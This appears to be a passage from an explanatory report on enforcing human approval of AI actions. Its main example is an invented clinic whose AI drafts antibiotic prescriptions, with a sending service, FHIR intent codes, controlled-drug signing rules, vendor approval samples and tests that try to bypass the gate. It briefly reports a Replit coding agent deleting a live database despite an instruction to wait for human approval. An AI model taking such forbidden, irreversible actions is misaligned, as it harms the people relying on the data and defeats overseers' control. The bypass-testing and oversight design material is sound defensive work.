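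The preamble to Spain's customer service law gives companies six months to adapt, but the binding provision gives them twelve. That period ends on 28 December 2026, according to Salvador's *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (2026). California's rule starts on 1 January 2027. Businesses there must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

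A right to reach a person helps only customers who suspect that something is wrong. Moffatt called Air Canada the same day as the chatbot conversation, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply for it after travelling. Moffatt thought the chatbot had already answered that question, so had no reason to ask it again.

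The person reviewing an AI's decision also needs the power to change the outcome. Air Canada's employee could see that the chatbot had misled Moffatt, but the airline still refused the refund. Spain requires companies to train their operators but doesn't expressly require them to let operators overturn the AI's decisions.

Spain's rules on replies may therefore help refused customers more. A company that rejects a complaint must answer every point the customer raised and give specific reasons, normally within 15 working days, or five days for billing disputes. It cannot send a generic reply. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned answer several times without fixing her problem, and she stopped using the product. A company covered by the Spanish law would have to give her a specific reply and, if challenged, prove that it had done so.

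How much this helps depends on how many customers ask for a person. In the invented example, the AI wrongly refused small refunds to 460 customers. If 100 of them asked for a person, and staff corrected 60% of those errors, 60 customers would get their money. The $200 threshold helped only 24. The 360 who didn't ask, many of them because they believed the AI, would still get nothing.

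## How software enforces an approval requirement

In the first section's example, an AI at an online clinic drafts a prescription for a woman with a probable bladder infection, and a clinician has to approve it. Suppose the draft is for the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for five days. To enforce the approval requirement, the clinic's software has to record the order's status, and a program outside the AI's control has to hold the order until a clinician approves it.

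### One order from draft to pharmacy

The order is always in one of six states: proposed, under review, approved, rejected, expired or sent. The software allows only these moves:

| From | To | Who or what makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| (new order) | Proposed | The AI |
| Proposed | Under review | A clinician who opens the order |
| Under review | Approved | The same clinician, by signing |
| Under review | Rejected | The same clinician, with a reason |
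| Approved | Under review | A clinician who edits the order, which cancels the approval |
| Proposed, under review or approved | Expired | A timer |
| Approved | Sent | The sending service |

The AI can only propose an order, and the software doesn't let an order go directly from proposed to sent. Once an order is rejected, expired or sent, its status can't change, so a second attempt needs a new proposal and a new review.

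The clinician may edit the order before signing. If she extends the course from five days to seven, her signature covers the seven-day version. If she changes the order after signing, it goes back under review and she has to sign again.

The clinic chooses the time limits. The software might remind the clinician after one hour, alert a second clinician after two, and let the proposal expire after eight. It should send a signed order within seconds, so the approval could expire after 30 minutes.

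### What the sending service checks

Only the *sending service*, a small program, has the credentials for the pharmacy network. It runs the same checks whoever asks it to send an order:

```
function send(order_id, approval_id):
    start a transaction and lock both records
    order    = load(order_id)
    approval = load(approval_id)

    require order.state == "approved"
    require signature_is_genuine(approval)
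    require approval.order_id == order_id
    require approval.fingerprint == hash(order)
    require approval.signer != order.prepared_by
    require may_prescribe(approval.signer, order)
    require now < approval.expires_at
    require approval.used == false

    approval.used = true
    order.state = "sent"
    add the order to the pharmacy outbox
    write to the log
    commit the transaction

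if any check fails or cannot run:
    undo all changes and send nothing
    log the attempt and alert a person
```

The AI's account has no access to the pharmacy network and can't create a signature, so the worst the AI can do here is propose a bad order, whether by mistake or because a patient talked it into one.

A clinic could instead add a line to the AI's instructions: "Ask a clinician before sending a prescription." The AI would still have the credentials, so this would be an assumed gate. It would work only if the model interpreted the line as intended and gave it more weight than anything a patient typed. Such instructions can fail, as g-AMIE's ban on advice did in a tenth of interviews. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the company responded by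 separating development databases from live ones. The instruction is still worth having, because an AI told only to propose will make fewer attempts that the software has to block.

The software enforces separation of duties by checking that the signer did not prepare the order, but this check only compares two account names. A second AI with signing rights could approve the first one's draft, so the clinic must give those rights only to people. The check also doesn't cover the clinician's own edits, so if she changes the dose and signs, nobody else has reviewed the new dose. Most clinics would accept this because physicians routinely write and sign their own prescriptions, but in the g-AMIE trial, the overseers' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

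A genuine signature may come from someone who isn't allowed to approve the order. A nurse may have no right to prescribe, or a physician may be licensed in Ohio but not in Utah, where the patient is. The service checks the signer's right to prescribe when it sends the order, because a licence that was valid when the clinician started work there may have lapsed since.

The *fingerprint* is a hash, like the code that ties a shopper's approval to a particular checkout. The software computes it from the order on the clinician's screen and stores it with her signature. The sending service computes it again just before sending. If a fault has changed 100 mg to 1,000 mg in the meantime, the hashes differ and the service doesn't send the order.

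A hash protects only the information that goes into it. If the clinic leaves out the name of the pharmacy, someone could redirect the prescription without cancelling the approval. If the patient writes, just after the clinician signs, that nitrofurantoin once gave her a rash, the check as written would still pass because the order hasn't changed. The clinic could include her interview and allergy list in the hash, so that a new message makes the check fail and the clinician reads it before signing again.

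Expiry deals with changes that nobody has entered into the record. Suppose the pharmacy network goes down on Monday just after the clinician signs, and comes back on Thursday. By then the woman may have a fever and need a different drug, or another doctor may have treated her.

An approval must also work only once. Software usually tries again when the network loses a message, which could give the patient two courses of the drug. Locking the approval's records stops two copies of the service from using it at once. The service may still have to send an order twice if the pharmacy's confirmation gets lost, so both messages should carry the same order number to let the pharmacy discard the duplicate.

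The last lines of the pseudocode make the gate fail closed. If the licence register is offline, the service can't confirm that the clinician may prescribe, so it sends nothing and alerts someone, who can ask a clinician to phone the pharmacy. If the woman's order expires, she should get a message telling her that nobody has reviewed it and whom to call.

A clinic needs a separate process for emergencies. Clinicians could approve in advance a fixed message that tells patients with a fever or back pain to go to an emergency department, and let the AI send it at any time. The AI could then warn patients immediately without being able to prescribe.

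The log should record every move and every refused attempt, with the time and the account responsible, and the AI should not be able to change it. If an order goes wrong, the clinic can see who approved which version. Fifty refused attempts in one night would also alert the clinic to a fault or an attack that had not yet harmed anyone.

The FDA's rules on electronic records apply to companies such as drug manufacturers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. A clinician who clicks "reviewed" may mean only that she has seen the order, not that she approves it. The signature must also be linked to its record so that no one can copy it to another record by ordinary means. According to eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, signers must not be able to readily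 disown a record they have signed.

### Proposals and orders in health records

Many health systems exchange records in FHIR, a format that the standards organisation HL7 maintains. Every FHIR request for a drug has an *intent*. In HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes*, a *proposal* is a suggestion from someone or something that does not intend to ensure it happens and does not authorise anyone to act. A *plan* expresses that intention but authorises nobody else to act. Only an *order* carries authorisation. The AI's draft for nitrofurantoin is therefore a proposal, and the pharmacy needs an order.

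HL7's draft guide *Clinical Order Workflows* requires software to create a new record for a clinician's order, with a reference to the AI's proposal, instead of turning the proposal into an order by changing a field. The clinic then keeps both what the AI suggested and what the clinician ordered, and can compare them later.

FHIR records a request's *status* separately, with values such as draft, active, revoked and completed. These don't match the clinic's six states. The draft guide treats "expired" as a reason for revoking an order. The status covers only the authorisation, so a separate record called a task tracks whether the order has gone to the pharmacy. The guide also advises systems to wait for a task, message or tag that signals them to act, rather than acting on an order merely because it exists. A clinic would therefore need to store its own states alongside the FHIR records.

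These distinctions describe authority but don't enforce it. HL7's *Pattern Request*, which defines the structure such requests share, leaves the rules about which changes are allowed up to each server. A generic server could let someone change the patient or the quantity on a completed request. The pattern also lists devices among the possible requesters, so a server might accept an order directly from an AI. The clinic has to add the rule that only clinicians' accounts can create orders.

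HL7 has also defined a label for records that AI has produced or altered. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains that the label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the result. An optional, fuller record can name the AI as author and a person as verifier. A pharmacist who sees only the label on the woman's prescription can't tell whether anyone checked the prescription.

### How the law protects prescriptions for controlled drugs

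For controlled drugs, such as opioids, American law already requires much of this design. Under eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), a practitioner's agent may enter the details of a prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it, and the practitioner remains responsible if the prescription breaks the rules. These rules don't cover nitrofurantoin or mention AI.

Signing requires two-factor authentication. eCFR's *Additional requirements for two-factor authentication* requires two of the same three kinds of proof as Europe's payment rules. Any device used must be separate from the computer, so malware can't sign with a stolen password alone.

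The information shown to an approver matters as much as the signature. Under eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, the prescription's details, including the patient's name and the drug, strength, quantity and directions for use, must stay on display while the practitioner signs. The display must also state that completing the authentication legally signs the prescription. A similar rule would have helped Citibank's approvers, who never saw the total that was about to leave the bank.

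eCFR's *Electronic prescription application requirements* adds that the software must not transmit an unsigned prescription, and that altering the required information after signing cancels it. Changes on the way to the pharmacy also invalidate it, though software may convert the data to another format. A clinic that uses a hash has to allow for this, because the same prescription in a new format can produce a different hash. It should either check the hash before any conversion or compute it from the contents alone.

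The rules let a practitioner sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient and the practitioner has marked each one as ready while its details were on the screen. Such a rule would have prevented Cigna's doctors from signing denials for 50 patients in ten seconds, as they reportedly did. But a practitioner can still mark each prescription as ready without reading it, and the rules set no minimum review time.

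The prescribing rules are better at discouraging people from switching off the controls. A prescription is invalid if any required function was disabled when the practitioner signed it. The software must also check its log every day for events such as attempts to tamper with records, and send practitioners a monthly list of the controlled drugs prescribed in their name. A practitioner who finds an unfamiliar prescription on the list must report it within one business day.

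When an electronic prescription fails to transmit, the practitioner can sign a printed copy that names the pharmacy and the time of the failed attempt. This lets the patient get the drug while still requiring a person to authorise it. To guard against a double supply, the pharmacist must check that nobody has already dispensed the electronic version.

### Agent platforms that pause and wait

Companies that host AI agents now offer a ready-made component for the waiting step. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a command, `waitForApproval`, that pauses a workflow and stores its state until a person responds, even if that takes months. The agent doesn't have to keep running, and the request isn't lost in a restart.

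The safety of an approval component depends on the code around it. Cloudflare's first example waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense claim, then processes the claim without checking whether an approval has arrived. A later example on the same page checks for one and stops with an error if the result is empty. If a timeout returns an empty result, as the later example implies, code copied from the first example would process a claim after seven days even if nobody had approved it.

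Other parts of the sample are also simpler than a clinic would need. The function that approves a claim accepts whatever approver name its caller supplies, and the sample screen always supplies "admin". Cloudflare calls the audit log immutable, but it is an ordinary database table, and nothing in the code stops a later command from changing it. Cloudflare has a stricter arrangement for actions that an AI takes by writing and running code. This comes closer to a bound approval because it saves the exact function the AI is trying to call, with all its inputs, and pauses before running it.

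Amazon's equivalent is Step Functions. The workflow issues a one-off code, called a task token, and stops until an approval application returns the token with a yes or a no. AWS notes that the application usually holds the credentials, so the reviewer never handles the token. In AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the reviewer responds to an email. A clinic would want that email to link to a screen where the clinician signs in, because otherwise anyone with access to the mailbox might be able to approve a prescription. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, another code sample, rejects any request that nobody answers within 24 hours.

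AWS has also published four designs for healthcare, with code, in *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences*. Its author, de Malliard, is an AI architect at the company.

| Where the pause happens | Who approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's framework, before it uses a tool | The person using the agent | Software that reaches the tool by another route avoids the check |
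| Inside each tool | The person using the agent, who must be a physician | Every tool needs its own check |
| In a separate workflow that emails an approver | A third party | In the sample, one approval can cover later patients |
| On the server that provides the tool | The person using the agent | Nobody else has to approve |

Only the sample with emailed approval involves a second person. In it, an agent asks an outside supervisor to approve a patient's discharge from hospital and saves the result in its session memory. The code later checks for the word "approved" but not which patient it was for. Once the supervisor has approved one discharge, the agent could therefore discharge a second patient in the same session without approval. A bound approval would prevent this, because the second patient's name would not match.

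The first design has a similar shortcut. A user who gets tired of prompts can answer "t", for trust, which lets the agent use that tool without asking again for the rest of the session. If the tool retrieves vital signs, the agent can then retrieve them for every patient. The second design also lets the user grant trust, but only for one type of action and one patient, which is much safer.

AWS's security guidance recommends that kind of limit. It allows standing permissions for routine operations if each one covers a specific command or resource and the organisation can revoke it, but advises against permissions that cover every future operation of a type. These samples are for teaching, and a developer would have to adapt them, but a missing check is easy to overlook in a sample that looks finished.

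### Choosing what needs approval

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead alone. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. For an invented clinic with 1,000 interviews a day, the result might look like this:

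| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Number a day | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a patient of an appointment | Annoyance | Yes | 3,000 | AI acts alone |
| Move a routine appointment by a day | Short delay | Usually | 200 | AI acts and tells staff |
| Send a patient to an emergency department | Unnecessary trip | Partly | 20 | AI acts and alerts a clinician |
| Prescribe an antibiotic | Allergic reaction or untreated kidney infection | Not once the patient takes it | 400 | Clinician approves |

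Volume matters because reviewers' time is limited. Approving the prescriptions, at two minutes each, takes about 13 hours of clinicians' time a day. Approving every reminder as well, at 20 seconds each, would add almost 17 hours and prevent very little harm.

Sending someone to hospital is a serious step that nobody can fully undo, so AWS's criteria of impact and reversibility suggest requiring approval. Those criteria alone would put emergency referrals in the wrong row, because the clinic also has to consider how much harm a delay would do.

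It is hard to decide whether reading data should require approval. AWS's security guidance lets read-only operations run without approval as a baseline, while its healthcare post requires approval before an agent reads a patient's vital signs or medical conditions. The stricter rule has a reason, since nobody can take back private information once the wrong person has seen it. But a clinician who had to approve each lookup during 1,000 interviews would soon choose the "trust" option out of habit. It would be better to let the AI read only the record of the patient it is interviewing, which protects other patients' privacy without any prompts.

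AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision about an action's risk if it has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could cause it to rate a dangerous request as safe. Fixed rules should make the decision instead, and they can also depend on circumstances such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. For example, a clinic that normally prescribes 20 antibiotics overnight could pause all prescribing when the count reaches 100.

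Automatic checks can also spare reviewers some work. AWS recommends filtering out proposals that break a fixed policy before a person sees them. For example, software could reject a proposal to prescribe an antibiotic to which the patient has a recorded allergy. HL7's *CDS Hooks Library* describes how existing record systems can pass a clinician's draft orders to outside software, which could warn of a dangerous combination of drugs before the clinician signs.

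### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can edit the list of actions that need approval can remove the requirement without changing any orders. The AI's account must therefore have no access to the list or to the sending service's code. A coding agent that works for the clinic should have access only if a person approves its changes. The clinic could require one clinician and one engineer to sign each change, and record in the log which version of the rules applied to each order.

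The rules for controlled drugs require at least two people to give someone permission to sign prescriptions. In a private practice, according to eCFR's *Requirements for establishing logical access control*, one designated person enters the permission and a second, who must be registered to prescribe controlled drugs, confirms it with two-factor authentication. One of them must check that the new signer's licence and registration are in good standing. In hospitals that vet their own practitioners, two people approve the list of signers, then two more people in a separate department enter and activate it. The practice or hospital must withdraw a signer's permission on the day it discovers that the signer's registration has lapsed or that the signer has lost the device used for signing.

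A manager at the invented clinic may have a good reason to loosen the rules, for example if clinicians have approved 2,000 nitrofurantoin orders without a known error. The decision should depend on evidence that review prevents harm, such as how often reviewers correct planted errors, and not on how often they agree with the AI. The person who proposes the change shouldn't be the only one to approve it, particularly if their budget pays for the reviewers.

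### Testing the gate

Before each new release, the clinic should try to bypass the approval gate. It should also do this regularly on the live system, using an invented patient. The pharmacy should receive nothing in these tests, unless two copies of the service try to send the same order, in which case it should receive only one prescription.

| Test | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Ask the service to send an order nobody has approved | The service trusts whoever calls it |
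| Use an approval that expired a minute ago | The service ignores the time limit or has the wrong time |
| Approve an order, change the dose in the database, then send it | The hash doesn't cover the dose |
| Turn off the approval service, then try to send | The software treats no answer as a yes |
| Have two copies of the service send the same order at once | One approval works twice |
| Sign as the AI or as a suspended clinician | The list of signers is wrong or out of date |
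| Log in to the pharmacy network with the AI's credentials | There is a way around the gate |

Testers should also turn off the other components one at a time, including the licence register and the log. They can shorten long time limits during these tests. A developer who had copied Cloudflare's first example could set the limit to one minute, leave the request unanswered and see whether the expense went through.

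A sending service that never sends anything would pass all of these tests, so the testers also need to confirm that a properly approved order reaches a test pharmacy and that the emergency message still goes out when the approval service is down. If a fault blocks valid prescriptions, staff will work around the approval check, perhaps by sharing the credentials for the pharmacy network, and may keep doing so after the fault is fixed.

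### Measuring the review

The same log can help the clinic judge its reviewers if it records when each review began. AWS recommends storing when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded, but if those times are 40 minutes apart, the order may have spent 39 of them in the queue. Recording when the order moved to "under review" lets the clinic separate waiting from reading. Even then, a very short review, as with Cigna's denials, suggests that the reviewer didn't read carefully, while a long one is weaker evidence that they did.

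A clinic can easily miscalculate its override rate, the share of proposals that clinicians reject or change. HL7's CDS Hooks standard lets a record system report whether a clinician accepted or overrode a suggestion, when, and optionally why, but not whether the clinician ignored it. If clinicians accept 600 of 1,000 suggestions, override 50 and ignore 350, the override rate calculated from the reports alone is about 8%, although clinicians did not follow 40% of the suggestions. Ignored proposals expire at an approval gate, so the clinic should count expired orders too.

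A sudden change in the override rate is usually more informative than its level. If a clinician overrides 12% of AI-drafted antibiotic orders in the morning and 1% after six hours of reviewing, she may be tired, or the afternoon's drafts may be better. The clinic could find out which by shuffling the drafts before clinicians review them.

Planted errors directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, while the other figures give only indirect evidence. The clinic creates an order with a known mistake for an invented patient. To make this safer, the sending service refuses every order for patients on a test list, even with a valid approval. Reviewers must not see the list, or they could recognise the invented patients. The tests should include omissions, such as a draft order for a bladder infection after an interview with no question about fever.

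With all of this in place, the software can show that someone using the clinician's credentials approved exactly this order for this patient at 2.32 in the afternoon. The rules for controlled drugs forbid practitioners to share their passwords or devices, partly because software can't always identify who is using them. Software also can't determine what the clinician was thinking. The clinic could make her tick a box confirming that the patient has no fever or back pain, but she can tick it without asking. If the patient has a kidney infection and the clinician signs without considering it, the order still passes every check and the pharmacy receives the prescription.
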